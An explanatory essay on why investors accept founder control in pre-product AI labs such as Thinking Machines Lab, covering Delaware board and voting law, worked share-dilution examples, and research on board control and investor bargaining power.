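# Why investors accept founder control when they fund AI labs without products

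## How founders and investors normally share control of a start-up

A founder who takes outside money usually gives up some control of the company over several rounds of investment. By the later rounds, the investors can often outvote the founder and appoint a different chief executive. But a few pre-product AI labs, meaning AI companies with nothing yet on sale, have raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on terms that leave the founder in charge even if the investors object. The best-documented case is Thinking Machines Lab, started by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Her vote on the board reportedly outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. People disagree about why investors accept such terms. Judging the explanations requires knowing what start-up investors ordinarily get and which parts of it give them control.

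### Shareholders and the board

Shareholders and directors share control of an American company. Shareholders, who normally have one vote per share, elect the directors and approve a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each kind of share). The directors, meeting as a board, are in charge of everything else. Most venture-backed companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and decides by a majority of the directors present.

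*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) lists the decisions a start-up's board makes: hiring and firing executives, approving large budget items, issuing shares, and starting a sale, a stock-market listing or a liquidation. Shareholders who disagree with the board cannot simply make these decisions themselves. Under Subchapter IX of the same Delaware law, *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, a merger begins with a board resolution approving the agreement, and shareholders vote afterwards. A shareholder with 60 per cent of the shares but no allies on the board would have to replace the directors before she could sell the company.

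Founders who own a majority of a start-up's shares may not control its board, meaning they may not be able to win a board vote without support from outside their own side. Founders and investors negotiate board control separately from ownership. They bargain over the seats at each funding round and write the result into the charter or a separate voting agreement, as Pollman (2019) explains in *Startup Governance*.

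### One company through two funding rounds

In an invented example, the two founders of a company called Larkspur hold 5.6 million ordinary shares, known as common stock, and its first employees hold 1.4 million. A venture capital fund then invests $3 million at $1 a share, in what investors call a seed round. At that price the seven million existing shares are worth $7 million, which is the pre-money valuation. Adding the new cash gives a post-money valuation of $10 million. Eighteen months later Larkspur creates another 500,000 shares for employees, and a second fund invests $20 million in the next round, the Series A, buying five million shares at $4 each. The pre-money valuation for this round is $42 million.

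| | At the start | After the seed round | After the Series A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 5.6m shares (80%) | 5.6m (56%) | 5.6m (36%) |
| Employees | 1.4m (20%) | 1.4m (14%) | 1.9m (12%) |
| Seed fund | none | 3.0m (30%) | 3.0m (19%) |
| Series A fund | none | none | 5.0m (32%) |
| Board | 2 founders | 2 founders, 1 investor | 2 founders, 2 investors, 1 independent |

This decline in the founders' stake is typical. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the records of start-ups that use the company's software, puts the median founding team's stake at about 56 per cent after a seed round and 36 per cent after a Series A. AI founders keep somewhat more than other founders at the next round, the Series B, with 27.3 per cent compared with 21.8 per cent.

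The two funds buy preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. Lawyers often start from a model charter that the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American trade body, offers free. In the 2023 edition of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, preferred shareholders vote alongside common shareholders, as if they had converted to common stock. They also have a liquidation preference, which is a right to get their money back first when somebody buys the company or it winds up. In the simplest version, each preferred shareholder receives the original price of the shares or what they would fetch as common stock, whichever is larger.

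Suppose a buyer offers $25 million for Larkspur after the Series A. The Series A fund takes back its $20 million and the seed fund its $3 million, which leaves $2 million for everyone else. The founders, who own 36 per cent, would collect about $1.5 million. At $310 million the preference makes no difference. Every share is worth $20, the funds convert, and the founders receive $112 million. The low offer therefore divides the shareholders, because the Series A fund would recover everything it put in and might lose it by waiting, while the founders have almost nothing to lose by refusing.

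A liquidation preference protects investors' money but gives them no control over the company. Financial protection can be quite strong even when investors have no say. Pollman gives the example of the payments company Square, whose late investors paid $15.46 a share and were promised at least $18.56 if the company went public. It listed at $9, and they received extra shares under the contract.

Control of the company comes from seats on its board. Under the model charter, the preferred shareholders elect one or more directors (investor directors), the common shareholders elect others, and all shareholders voting together fill the remaining seats. Larkspur's fifth director is independent, meaning tied to neither the founders nor the investors. To keep her independent, I have to add to the example a voting agreement that requires both sides to approve the choice.

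Without it, the two funds, which now hold just over half the votes, could fill the fifth seat alone and control the board.

A fund that gets no seat may settle for a board observer, who can attend meetings but has no vote. Ewens and Malenko briefly mention observers as a way for a company to get advice without giving up voting power. An observer learns what the board plans to do and can argue against it, but cannot block it.

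All directors, whoever chose them, owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and with care. Investor directors also owe duties to their own fund's backers, and these duties can conflict, as the $25 million offer shows. A company can also become a public benefit corporation under Subchapter XV of the Delaware law. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

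### What a veto can and cannot do

Investors without a board majority still have protective provisions, which list the decisions that require the preferred shareholders' consent. The model charter's list includes selling or dissolving the company, changing the charter, issuing shares that rank equal to or above the existing preferred stock, paying dividends, and borrowing above an agreed limit. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, the list tends to be short in the first rounds and to grow as the company raises more.

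NVCA's drafters point out that preferred shareholders may generally use these vetoes in their own economic interest, whereas an investor director voting on the same matter must consider the company and all its shareholders. As a compromise, some charters give the approval right to the investor directors instead, which makes it weaker because of that duty.

The protection a veto gives investors also depends on its wording. Pollman recounts a dispute at Juniper Financial, an online bank whose early investors, including the venture firm Benchmark, believed they could veto a new share issue that would dilute them. The company structured the financing as a merger. In 2002 a Delaware court read the veto narrowly and refused to stop the deal, which cut the early investors' combined stake from 29 per cent to 7 per cent and their liquidation preference from $115 million to $15 million. The veto in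 the model charter now covers the listed acts whether the company does them directly or through a merger.

Even a perfectly drafted veto only lets an investor block decisions. After Larkspur's seed round, the fund has one of the three board seats and a full set of protective provisions. It can block a sale for $8 million, but it cannot accept an excellent offer that the founders turn down. It also cannot replace the chief executive, or end a research project it thinks hopeless if the founders can pay for the work without doing anything that needs the fund's consent. For all of these it needs a majority of the board. After the Series A, the two investor directors could get a majority by persuading the independent director. With a third seat of their own, they would have a majority without the independent director.

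Ewens and Malenko cite research by Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried, which found that when venture-backed companies were sold, common shareholders were more likely to be paid before the investors had collected their full preference if the investors lacked board control. In effect, the investors gave up part of their preference to win the other directors' votes. At Larkspur, the Series A fund might offer the founders $3 million of its $20 million to get the low offer approved.

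Founders usually control the first board. Independent directors then gain the deciding vote, commonly around the second financing, and investors often gain a majority later. In Ewens and Malenko's sample, investors had a majority in 62 per cent of companies by the fourth financing.

Two devices let a founder avoid this path. One is super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each. Subchapter V of the Delaware law, *Stock and Dividends*, allows them by permitting classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power. A company with two classes of common share that carry different numbers of votes is called dual-class. Airbnb adopted this structure while it was still private, with ten votes per share in one class and one in the other. If the Larkspur founders' shares carried ten votes each, their 36 per cent of the company would give them 85 per cent of the shareholder vote, enough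 to decide any question put to all the shareholders together. They still could not choose or remove the directors whom the preferred shareholders elect alone, or override the investors' vetoes.

The other device is a weighted board vote. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give a director more than one vote, and a "majority" of the directors then means a majority of the votes. If one founder had five votes on Larkspur's five-person board and the other directors had one each, she could outvote all four of them together. Investors would lose the main benefit of their board seats. Their directors would still see the accounts and join the discussion, but they could not dismiss her as chief executive or begin a sale, even with the independent director's support. If the founders' class of shares elects her, only that class can remove her from the board without cause.

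A controlling founder is one who can decide shareholder votes, board votes or both without anyone else's agreement. The model charter's optional protective provisions include a veto over any change in the number of votes a director casts, which investors can use to prevent a founder from gaining control after they invest. If a founder has controlling votes from the first round, the investors have normally agreed to this in advance.

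### Why a lab without a product is different

The usual arrangement for sharing control is based on investors providing money in stages. Pollman reports that start-ups usually issue a new class of shares every 12 to 24 months, and each round gives investors a chance to reassess the company and stop investing. Larkspur's seed fund invested $3 million when the company had only an idea, but the Series A fund could examine 18 months of work before investing $20 million. Investors usually risk modest sums while the uncertainty is greatest. Pollman cites a 2016 speech by the head of the US securities regulator, who put the average amount raised by failed start-ups at $11 million.

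A pre-product lab may raise a hundred times that in its first round, largely to pay for computing and researchers. Investors could still pay in instalments, and NVCA (2025) has added standard terms for funding that depends on dates or milestones. If they provide all the money at once, threatening to withhold further funding gives them little influence until the lab runs low on cash.

Directors also have difficulty judging how such a company is doing. If a start-up sells something, directors with no technical training can follow its customers and revenue. A lab's board has research results and the founder's account of them, and a year without a breakthrough could mean the plan is failing or the work needs longer. Biotechnology is probably the closest older comparison, since drug companies also spend heavily for years before they sell anything. Pollman notes that these companies developed their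 own arrangements, including joint ventures with large pharmaceutical firms.

Much of an early lab's value depends on a few researchers, who can resign. If a lab raises $1 billion, spends $700 million on computing and then loses its best people, the liquidation preference gives the investors first claim on the remaining $300 million and on whatever a buyer will pay for unfinished models. Board control is also worth less in such a lab, because the researchers may leave if the board dismisses the founder.

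## What Thinking Machines Lab's investors agreed to, and how common such terms are

Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in mid-2025, within months of its founding and before it had anything to sell. Its first product, a tool for customising AI models released by other developers, launched that October. Most coverage of its control terms relies on reporting by The Information, a technology news site, from spring 2025, when Murati was still talking to investors. According to documents that potential investors had received, she would have a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), also citing The Information, says the founding team, which included many researchers and advisers from OpenAI, would hold super-voting shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares.

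By 23 June the lab had raised close to $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture firm, led the round, and Accel and Conviction Partners took part. When the company announced the deal in July, SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) named several more investors, including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* gives the later valuation as $12 billion, which is the original $10 billion plus the $2 billion of new money. The valuation therefore probably had not shot up since the early talks, although SiliconANGLE reported that it had.

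At that price, the new investors own about a sixth of the company. Founders, employees and any earlier shareholders own the rest, so the founding team could probably have won a shareholder vote in 2025 with ordinary one-vote shares. The weighted board vote matters from the first board meeting, while the 100-vote shares will matter more after the lab has sold further stakes.

These terms come from documents describing a deal that had not yet closed, and the investors may have negotiated changes afterwards. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply. After the deal closed, McKay reported in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* that Murati has more voting power than all the other directors combined. Built In says the same, but both may be repeating the first reports. McKay also reported a minimum investment of $50 million,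 but the government of Albania, where Murati was born, invested $10 million, so at least one reported condition did not apply to everyone.

Neither Garfinkle nor McKay says whether the preferred shareholders kept the usual vetoes over a sale, new senior shares or heavy borrowing. If they did, Murati can refuse any offer for the company but needs their consent to accept one. Garfinkle and McKay also don't say whether her extra votes expire or depend on a condition such as her staying on as chief executive. They don't name the directors either, so it is unclear whether Andreessen Horowitz has a board seat.

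Thinking Machines' charter would show part of what its investors agreed to, including the number of votes per share and per director and any vetoes attached to the preferred stock. It would probably not name the current directors, and the investors may have other rights in separate contracts. If the lab is a Delaware corporation, as most venture-backed companies are, any unequal director votes have to be in the charter, as the law firm Mintz explains. Outsiders can get charters from the state. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong obtained Anthropic's, with its past versions, for the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

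### Five votes against four

"All the others plus one" gives the founder a majority on a board of any size. On a five-person board she casts 5 votes against the others' 4, and if later investors add two seats, she casts 7 against 6. With a fixed five votes, she would control the five-person board but could be outvoted 6 to 5 on the seven-person board.

Investors gain board seats as a company raises more rounds, and their directors can eventually outnumber the founders and independents. Greg Sands, who founded the venture firm Costanoa Ventures, told Garfinkle that this is one of the problems the arrangement addresses. Because Murati's vote grows with the board, she could give every new investor a seat and still control the outcome.

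In a follow-up article, The Information described her as having, in essence, a full veto over board decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and approving their pay. But with a majority of the votes, she can also pass a resolution that every other director opposes. Unless the investors can veto it, she could spend most of the $2 billion on a research project the rest of the board considers hopeless.

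Section 141(d), in the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, allows a director to have extra votes, whether or not a separate class of shareholders elects that director. The extra votes also count on any board committee where the director sits, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

The same rule affects whether a board has a quorum, the majority of directors who must normally be present before it can act. When directors have unequal votes, Delaware counts that majority by votes, so a founder with 5 of the 9 votes appears to be a quorum by herself, while the other four directors cannot hold a valid meeting without her.

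Garfinkle notes that Murati might choose not to vote. If she attended but abstained, the other directors still could not pass a resolution under the default rules, because they hold four of the nine votes and need a majority of the votes present. If she stayed away, they could act only if the bylaws set a lower quorum, which Delaware law permits.

The other directors keep a right to be heard. Under the default rule, a board can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing, so a single objector can force the founder to hold a meeting, though she would still win the vote.

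Unequal voting power among directors is not new in venture capital, but it has usually favoured investors. Mintz notes that ordinary financing contracts often require an investor director's approval for decisions such as taking on debt, hiring or firing executives, or selling important technology. Mintz counts this veto, which other directors lack, as a form of unequal voting. In 2018 the NVCA changed its model charter to help make these approval rights enforceable.

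Murati can use her votes to pass or block a decision, whereas investors with an approval right can only block one. A company can have both arrangements, so if Thinking Machines' charter requires an investor director to approve new debt, Murati's board majority would not be enough for the company to borrow.

### How few shares the founders need

Votes at shareholder meetings follow a similar rule. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders* (2019), each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Suppose a group owns a fraction f of a company's shares and has k votes per share, while everyone else has one. The group's portion of the votes is

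kf / (kf + 1 − f)

This is more than half when kf is greater than 1 − f, that is, when f is greater than 1/(k + 1). The group therefore needs about 9.1 per cent of the company if its shares carry ten votes each, and about 1 per cent if they carry 100.

Few founding teams' stakes ever fall that low. *Only 1 in 5 Founding Teams Own 50 Percent After Series A* (Walker, 2025) gives founding teams' median stakes from Carta's data on more than 3,500 American start-ups. The table applies the formula to those medians.

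| After this round | Median founding team's stake | Its votes at 10 per share | Its votes at 100 per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 55.1% | 92% | 99% |
| Series A | 36.6% | 85% | 98% |
| Series B | 23.5% | 75% | 97% |
| Series C | 17.5% | 68% | 95% |
| Series D | 10.9% | 55% | 92% |

The median founding team has lost its voting majority by the Series A if its shares carry one vote each, but keeps a narrow majority after the Series D if they carry ten. Walker's data leave out "deep tech" companies, which may include some AI labs, and a lab that keeps buying computing power could sell a larger stake than a typical software company does.

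Even so, 100 votes per share seems far more than founders need to protect their control from dilution alone. If a founding team starts with 60 per cent and new investors take a fifth of the company in every round, the team loses its majority at the ninth round with ten-vote shares and at the nineteenth with 100-vote shares. Having 100 votes per share would be more useful if the founders wanted to sell most of their own shares, or if several of them left and their shares lost the extra votes.

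The 100-vote shares reportedly belong to the founding team, and Murati is only one member of it. Suppose she owns 15 per cent of the company, her founding colleagues 25 per cent and everyone else 60 per cent. She would have about 37 per cent of the shareholder votes, her colleagues 62 per cent and everyone else 1.5 per cent. Her colleagues could outvote her if they acted together, unless they had signed an agreement to vote with her or let her vote for them.

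The shareholders who elect Murati to the board can normally remove her, and she would then lose her extra votes there. In this invented case, the outside investors could not remove her even if every ordinary employee sided with them, but her co-founders might be able to. Two co-founders and another member of the founding team moved to OpenAI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The coverage of the round does not describe the terms that would determine whether they kept their extra votes as shareholders.

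Murati's weighted board vote gave her control over the board that super-voting shares alone would not have. At Larkspur, the invented company in the previous section, the founders held ten-vote shares, but the two investor directors and the independent director could still have dismissed a founder as chief executive. A founder with a weighted board vote can defeat the dismissal at the meeting itself.

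A weighted board vote does not decide questions that go to shareholders. To complete a merger that investors oppose, a founder needs enough votes both on the board and among shareholders, and the investors must have no veto.

### The terms that other AI founders ask for

Murati's terms are an extreme version of what founders have been seeking in the most competitive AI deals. In May 2026 Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In*, a law firm's guide to these deals, listed the control terms that founders most often negotiate:

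- Control of the board, through either a majority of the seats or extra votes for the seats that founders hold.
- Super-voting common shares, typically with ten votes each.
- Founder vetoes over matters such as mergers, future financings, changes in the company's direction, and the hiring and firing of executives.
- Limits on the vetoes that investors would normally have.

According to Goodwin, the board rights do not require the founder to keep working at the company, so a founder could give up an operating job and still control the board. Investors who accepted founder control because they wanted a particular person to run a lab's research might want that control to end when the person stopped running it, but under terms like these it would continue.

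Founders hold their vetoes as common shareholders, so, like preferred shareholders, they can use them with fewer concerns about fiduciary duty than a director would have. Goodwin notes that founders' vetoes are often narrower than standard investor vetoes, but that it is historically unusual for common shareholders to have them at all.

Investors' power to veto a sale often depends on the price. Suppose investors pay $2 billion for a sixth of a lab and may veto only a sale that would return less than twice their money. They would double their money if the lab sold for $24 billion, so they could block a sale at $20 billion but not one at $25 billion, even if they expected the lab to be worth ten times as much in a few years. This clause gives investors some protection against a bad sale but lets the founder decide whether to accept an offer above the threshold.

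Goodwin also describes first financings that combine two rounds in a single closing, under a contract that sets a higher price for the second round. Investors normally see what a company did with the first round's money before deciding whether to invest again. Combining the rounds removes at least part of that check, and an investor without board control has few others.

None of these terms is new by itself. The founders of Google, Facebook and Snap all secured lasting control, and Goodwin compares these terms with the share structures Google and Facebook had when they went public. According to Goodwin, AI founders now ask for several of the terms together, as early as their first round from professional investors. Google and Facebook had been running businesses for years before they went public, whereas a pre-product lab has little beyond its team and its plans.

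Goodwin says the shift is happening "only in a narrow slice of the market", where investors compete hardest or the founders have an exceptional record or revenue outlook. Even in that slice, the 100 votes per share at Thinking Machines are ten times the typical number.

### What is known about other labs

The control terms at Thinking Machines became public because reporters learned what was in the investor documents. Coverage of other large first rounds often deals only with the money and the people, so a lab with unreported voting terms could have ordinary ones or ones like Murati's.

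McKay cites Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, as a precedent for the Thinking Machines deal. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation without a product. The two deals are comparable in size, but McKay gives no board or voting terms for Safe Superintelligence, so the example does not show that its investors accepted founder control.

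Humans&, a three-month-old lab with about 20 AI experts, raised $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation in January 2026. Georges Harik, one of its founders, was also one of the round's two lead investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). If Harik bought the same preferred stock as the other investors, he would also have a say in how holders of that stock use their vetoes. The article does not cover voting rights or board seats.

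Investors bought about 6 per cent of Safe Superintelligence in that round and about 11 per cent of Humans&, compared with about 17 per cent of Thinking Machines. Walker puts the usual figure for a seed round at 20 per cent. Founders who raise this much while selling so little may keep a majority of the shareholder vote for several rounds without super-voting shares, but their position on the board depends on what they negotiate.

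Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, co-founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in its seed round. He is its best-known founder, but he serves as executive chairman while Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. These roles do not establish who controls the board. Delaware's rule on director votes may not apply to the company, depending on where it incorporated.

Four prominent AI and computing researchers launched Discovery Loop, a Delaware public benefit corporation, in August 2026. Its law firm, WSGR, named Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures as lead investors and Alphabet as an investor and long-term supplier of computing. The announcement does not include voting terms. Thinking Machines is also a public benefit corporation, so that legal form does not prevent one founder from holding most of the board's votes.

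### Whether the weighted vote will spread

Nnamdi Okike, managing partner of 645 Ventures, told Garfinkle that weighted board votes like Murati's were unlikely to become common because investors would not agree to them. He argued that if one founder can win every vote, the other directors have no real role in major decisions such as when to sell the company.

This describes well what investors give up, but it is weaker as a prediction about the most sought-after labs, since Murati's investors put in $2 billion anyway. Some funds did turn the deal down, but according to McKay's sources that was because she offered no information about products or financial plans, so their refusal is not evidence that investors reject founder control.

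Sands told Garfinkle that in 25 years of investing he had never seen a weighted vote of this kind until one came up in another deal he was considering, shortly before he read about Murati's. The Information reported that the other company was a defence AI start-up, and that lawyers thought such control was unprecedented but might be becoming more mainstream.

Sands learned of two cases in about a month, but he came across only one in his own work and read about the other in the news, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Neither article names the defence company or mentions whether it closed the round on those terms. One investor's experience also cannot show how often founders ask for a weighted vote or how often they get one.

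Goodwin's list is better evidence that the idea has spread. A year after lawyers called Murati's control unprecedented, the firm listed extra votes for founder-held seats among the common ways AI founders seek control of a board. But the list doesn't count the deals or separate founders who got extra votes from those who got a majority of the seats. So Okike is probably right about start-ups in general, for which Goodwin also reports conventional terms. Weighted votes already seem to be a normal request, though, at the few labs that investors compete hardest to fund.

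Whether these terms become common outside that group may depend on how long the competition lasts. Goodwin warns that founders' lawyers can cite unusual terms from well-known deals as precedents, which is how such terms reach the rest of the market. Garfinkle, by contrast, expects that founders will have to earn their control again at each round and that investors will ask for more traditional terms if results are mediocre. Thinking Machines may soon face that test, since in September 2026 it was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*).

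## The view that competition for deals left investors no choice

A fund that wanted part of Thinking Machines in 2025 could have asked for an ordinary board, but Murati had other funds to turn to. Greg Sands told Garfinkle that it was "a moment of extreme leverage", which he attributed to Murati's record and to the size of the opportunities and stakes in AI. If he is right, a fund could have disliked her terms and still accepted them because it believed that, if it held out for normal board rights, a rival would sign without them. The funds might have been better off if they had all insisted on those rights, but one that insisted alone would have lost the deal.

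Goodwin explains why there might be so many willing rivals. Private capital funds held a record $4.63 trillion of unspent money worldwide in mid-2025, much of it in funds with little time left to invest it. Investors also think they have only months to buy a meaningful stake in the leading AI companies. A fund manager who waits for better terms risks missing those companies and being left with money still to invest. The Information reported that investors were "getting more creative" to win over AI founders, especially former executives of labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

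Don Butler, a managing director at the venture firm Thomvest, told Garfinkle that only proven, repeat entrepreneurs get this much control of a board. But if bargaining power decides who controls a company, founders of ordinary start-ups should also keep more control when they need less money or have more places to get it.

### What the boards of 7,780 start-ups show

Ewens and Malenko tested this on 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They took most directors' names from Form D, which companies file with the US securities regulator when they sell shares privately. The form also shows which directors are executives. They combined these filings with a commercial database and looked up the remaining directors by hand to check for ties to the investors or the company.

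Ewens and Malenko then counted seats to determine who controlled each board. They classified a board as investor-controlled if investors held more than half the seats, or exactly half while executives held fewer. They applied the same rule to executives, whom they treated as the founders' side. On most of the other boards, independent directors had the deciding vote, which the two call shared control.

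Founders controlled 47 per cent of boards at the first financing. At the second, 36 per cent of boards had shared control, and by the fourth, investors controlled 62 per cent. These figures are based on board seats, the usual means of keeping control, so they would not reflect a weighted board vote. If one founder had five votes on Larkspur's five-person board, Ewens and Malenko would still record shared control, because the founders and the investors have two seats each.

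Among start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2003, investors controlled 60 per cent of boards after the second financing, compared with about 25 per cent among those that first raised it in 2013. Founder control almost doubled over the same period. Ewens and Malenko connect this shift to a growing supply of money. Deregulation in 1996 made it easier for venture funds to raise large sums, and mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds later began investing directly in start-ups.

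The trend seems to have continued after their data end. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) finds that among companies listing on American stock markets, the share with unequal voting rights rose from about 10 per cent in 2000 to about 35 per cent in 2025. The recent increase was mainly among founder-led, venture-backed technology companies.

Many other things changed over those years, so the trend alone does not show that competition among investors caused the shift. Ewens and Malenko therefore tested whether founders controlled more boards at first financings when investors had less bargaining power, which they measured in three ways. For each measure, the table compares founder control with its level when investors' bargaining power was about average. Overall, founders controlled 46 per cent of these boards.

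| Measure of investors' position | Founder control when investors were weaker | Founder control when investors were stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price: the average stake investors got in the industry's early rounds a year earlier | 7 points higher | 13 points lower |
| Regional capital: money that local venture funds had raised but not yet invested | 4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Exits: the number of acquisitions in the industry, which give founders an alternative to raising more money | 6 points higher | 8 points lower |

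The results are all in the direction the leverage explanation predicts, but they are weakest for regional capital, the measure closest to Goodwin's account. When Ewens and Malenko divided the years more finely, into fifths by unspent capital, founder control was not clearly higher in the top fifth than in the middle fifth. They attribute this to imprecise data, since many funds invest outside their home region.

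The results for price are the clearest but harder to interpret, because investors who are excited about an industry may pay more and ask for less control even without competing investors. The comparisons also don't adjust for the year, so anything that raised both prices and founder control over time could look like an effect of bargaining power.

Ewens and Malenko's test using cloud computing avoids most of these problems. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power through the cloud, so many internet start-ups no longer had to buy their own servers. This greatly reduced the cost of starting a company in some industries but hardly affected others. The test compares Series A rounds in the two groups before and after the change, from 2002 to 2010. A boom or slump that affected all start-ups equally would not distort this comparison.

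Founder control rose by 6.7 percentage points in the affected industries relative to the others, or 19 per cent of its average. Investor control fell by 7.3 points, or 25 per cent of its average. The results held when Ewens and Malenko adjusted for ownership, so founders didn't keep more seats only because they sold fewer shares. This is good evidence that founders give up control partly because they need investors' money.

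### Why a lab's need for money should favour investors

The cloud result makes it harder to explain Murati's terms by leverage. Cheap computing helped founders keep control because it reduced the amount they had to raise. A pre-product lab has to raise a huge amount, largely to pay for computing, so its investors should have more control than usual.

Another of Ewens and Malenko's results supports the same conclusion. Among start-ups at the same financing round, in the same industry and year, each doubling of the total capital raised was associated with about a 7-percentage-point lower chance of founder control and a similarly higher chance of investor control.

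The median company in Ewens and Malenko's sample raised about $13 million in total. Thinking Machines raised about 150 times that in a single round, which is more than seven doublings. Extending the pattern that far would lower the chance of founder control by about 50 percentage points, to below zero. The regression isn't reliable so far outside the sample, but within it, raising large amounts of capital clearly went with less founder control.

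Ewens and Malenko base the cloud test on a theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which an investor will fund a company only if the expected return is high enough. Control can help secure that return, but so can a larger share of the company. Ewens and Malenko note that as a start-up becomes more valuable, it may be able to satisfy investors with shares alone. A lab could therefore need a great deal of money and still keep control, if investors expected a high enough return from their shares.

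The amount of money on offer also matters. If a lab needs $2 billion and investors would provide $6 billion, the founder can replace any investor who asks for a board majority. If they would provide only $2 billion, the founder needs every investor, so each can hold out for one. An abundant supply of capital could therefore cancel the bargaining power that investors gain when a lab needs a lot of it.

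### Whether there is enough money to explain it

According to NVCA (2026), American venture deals were worth $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 44 per cent more than in the whole of the previous record year. AI companies received 82.7 per cent of that money. In April, NVCA also reported that hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and large companies were providing a growing share of the capital, so a lab can seek money from them as well as from venture funds.

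But venture funds themselves raised only $108.5 billion in the same nine months, and 78.1 per cent of that went to funds of at least $500 million. In *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, the PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford (2025) says that funds of that size hold more than half of American venture capital's unspent money, up from about 40 per cent a decade earlier. PitchBook (2026) reports that five firms raised 73.1 per cent of all new commitments in the first quarter of 2026.

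Goodwin's $4.63 trillion figure therefore makes the competition look broader than it is. It covers private capital funds of every kind, including those that buy mature companies, and most of that money was unlikely to go to an AI lab. Few venture funds can afford to invest in a large first round. A $500 million fund that met the reported $50 million minimum at Thinking Machines would have put a tenth of its money into one company without a product.

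SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from Goodwin. It reports that fundraising by venture funds was at its lowest in a decade, which gave leverage to investors who still had cash.

Both accounts can be right, because they probably describe different companies. An ordinary start-up may struggle to find a fund with money to invest, while the few funds that have money bid against each other for the same few labs. Even two bidders can be enough for a founder to keep control. If each fund can lead the round and would rather invest without board control than miss the deal, neither can insist on control.

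Some of the money also comes from investors that are not venture funds. According to Stanford, large technology companies provided much of the capital in the four biggest deals of 2025. Thinking Machines' backers included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. A company that sells chips to a lab may want different things from the investment than a fund does.

Abundant capital probably explains how a few founders could raise billions without giving up control. But it was abundant for them because investors already thought their labs might become extremely valuable. Even Murati's leverage had limits, since some funds turned her down.

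### Why founders might take control instead of a higher price

A founder with leverage can get a better deal, but could take the gain as a higher valuation instead of control. Suppose a lab wants to raise $2 billion and has two offers. One fund accepts founder control and values the lab at $10 billion before the investment. The other wants an ordinary board and values it at $14 billion. The existing shareholders would give up 16.7 per cent of the company under the first offer and 12.5 per cent under the second. If the founder chooses control, the shareholders give up about 4 percentage points more, worth $500 million at the first offer's post-money valuation of $12 billion.

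The founder has plenty of leverage in either case. Why she takes the first offer also depends on what control is worth to each side. If the investors valued the power to replace her at $1 billion, they could pay her well over $500 million for it and still come out ahead. So if she keeps control, either she values it very highly or the investors don't think they are losing much. She might value it because it lets her pursue a research programme that another chief executive would cancel. Economists call such gains private benefits of control.

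Competition does not explain either of these valuations, and I think this is the biggest gap in the leverage explanation. Competition explains why founders do well in negotiations when many investors want the same deal, but not, without some further reason, why they end up with a weighted board vote instead of a larger share of the company.

Murati may not have had to accept a lower price. Safe Superintelligence sold a much smaller stake for the same $2 billion, but its control terms have not been reported, and investors may have thought the company was worth more.

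Ewens and Malenko's price results suggest that founders have often won better prices and more control at the same time. In the industries and years where investors got smaller stakes for their money, founders also controlled more boards. This makes sense if founders care less about extra money as they get richer. A founder whose shares are already worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper may care more about not being fired than about owning another 1 per cent.

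Investors may also prefer to compete on terms other than price. A higher price costs them something in every outcome. In the example above, the extra 4 per cent of the company would be worth about $4 billion if the lab reached a value of $100 billion and issued no more shares. Investors lose nothing by giving up board control if they and the founder go on to agree about everything important, so a fund that expects to agree with her will see control as a small concession.

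A very high valuation can cause trouble for the founder too. If the next round values the company at less, the exercise price of employees' stock options may be higher than the current share price. In Stevens (2022), *The role of board members during a market downturn*, Butler described founders' fear of having to explain this to their staff. A founder who expects to raise money again soon may therefore prefer better terms to the highest possible valuation.

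Funds have found other ways to make their offers more attractive. Some buy part of the founder's own shares, which gives her cash long before the company is sold or goes public. Fortune (2025) reports that when the crypto payments company Mesh raised $82 million, $20 million went to its founder. The chief executive of Farcaster, a social network, received at least $15 million from a $150 million round. According to Goodwin, financing contracts in the most competitive AI deals sometimes set dates when founders can sell shares.

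When every serious bidder offers a founder the same terms, those terms do less to distinguish any one bid. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas note in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that founders of sought-after start-ups now commonly hold super-voting shares. A founder with several offers can expect those shares and ask for something stronger, such as extra votes on the board, which could explain why the terms have become more extreme.

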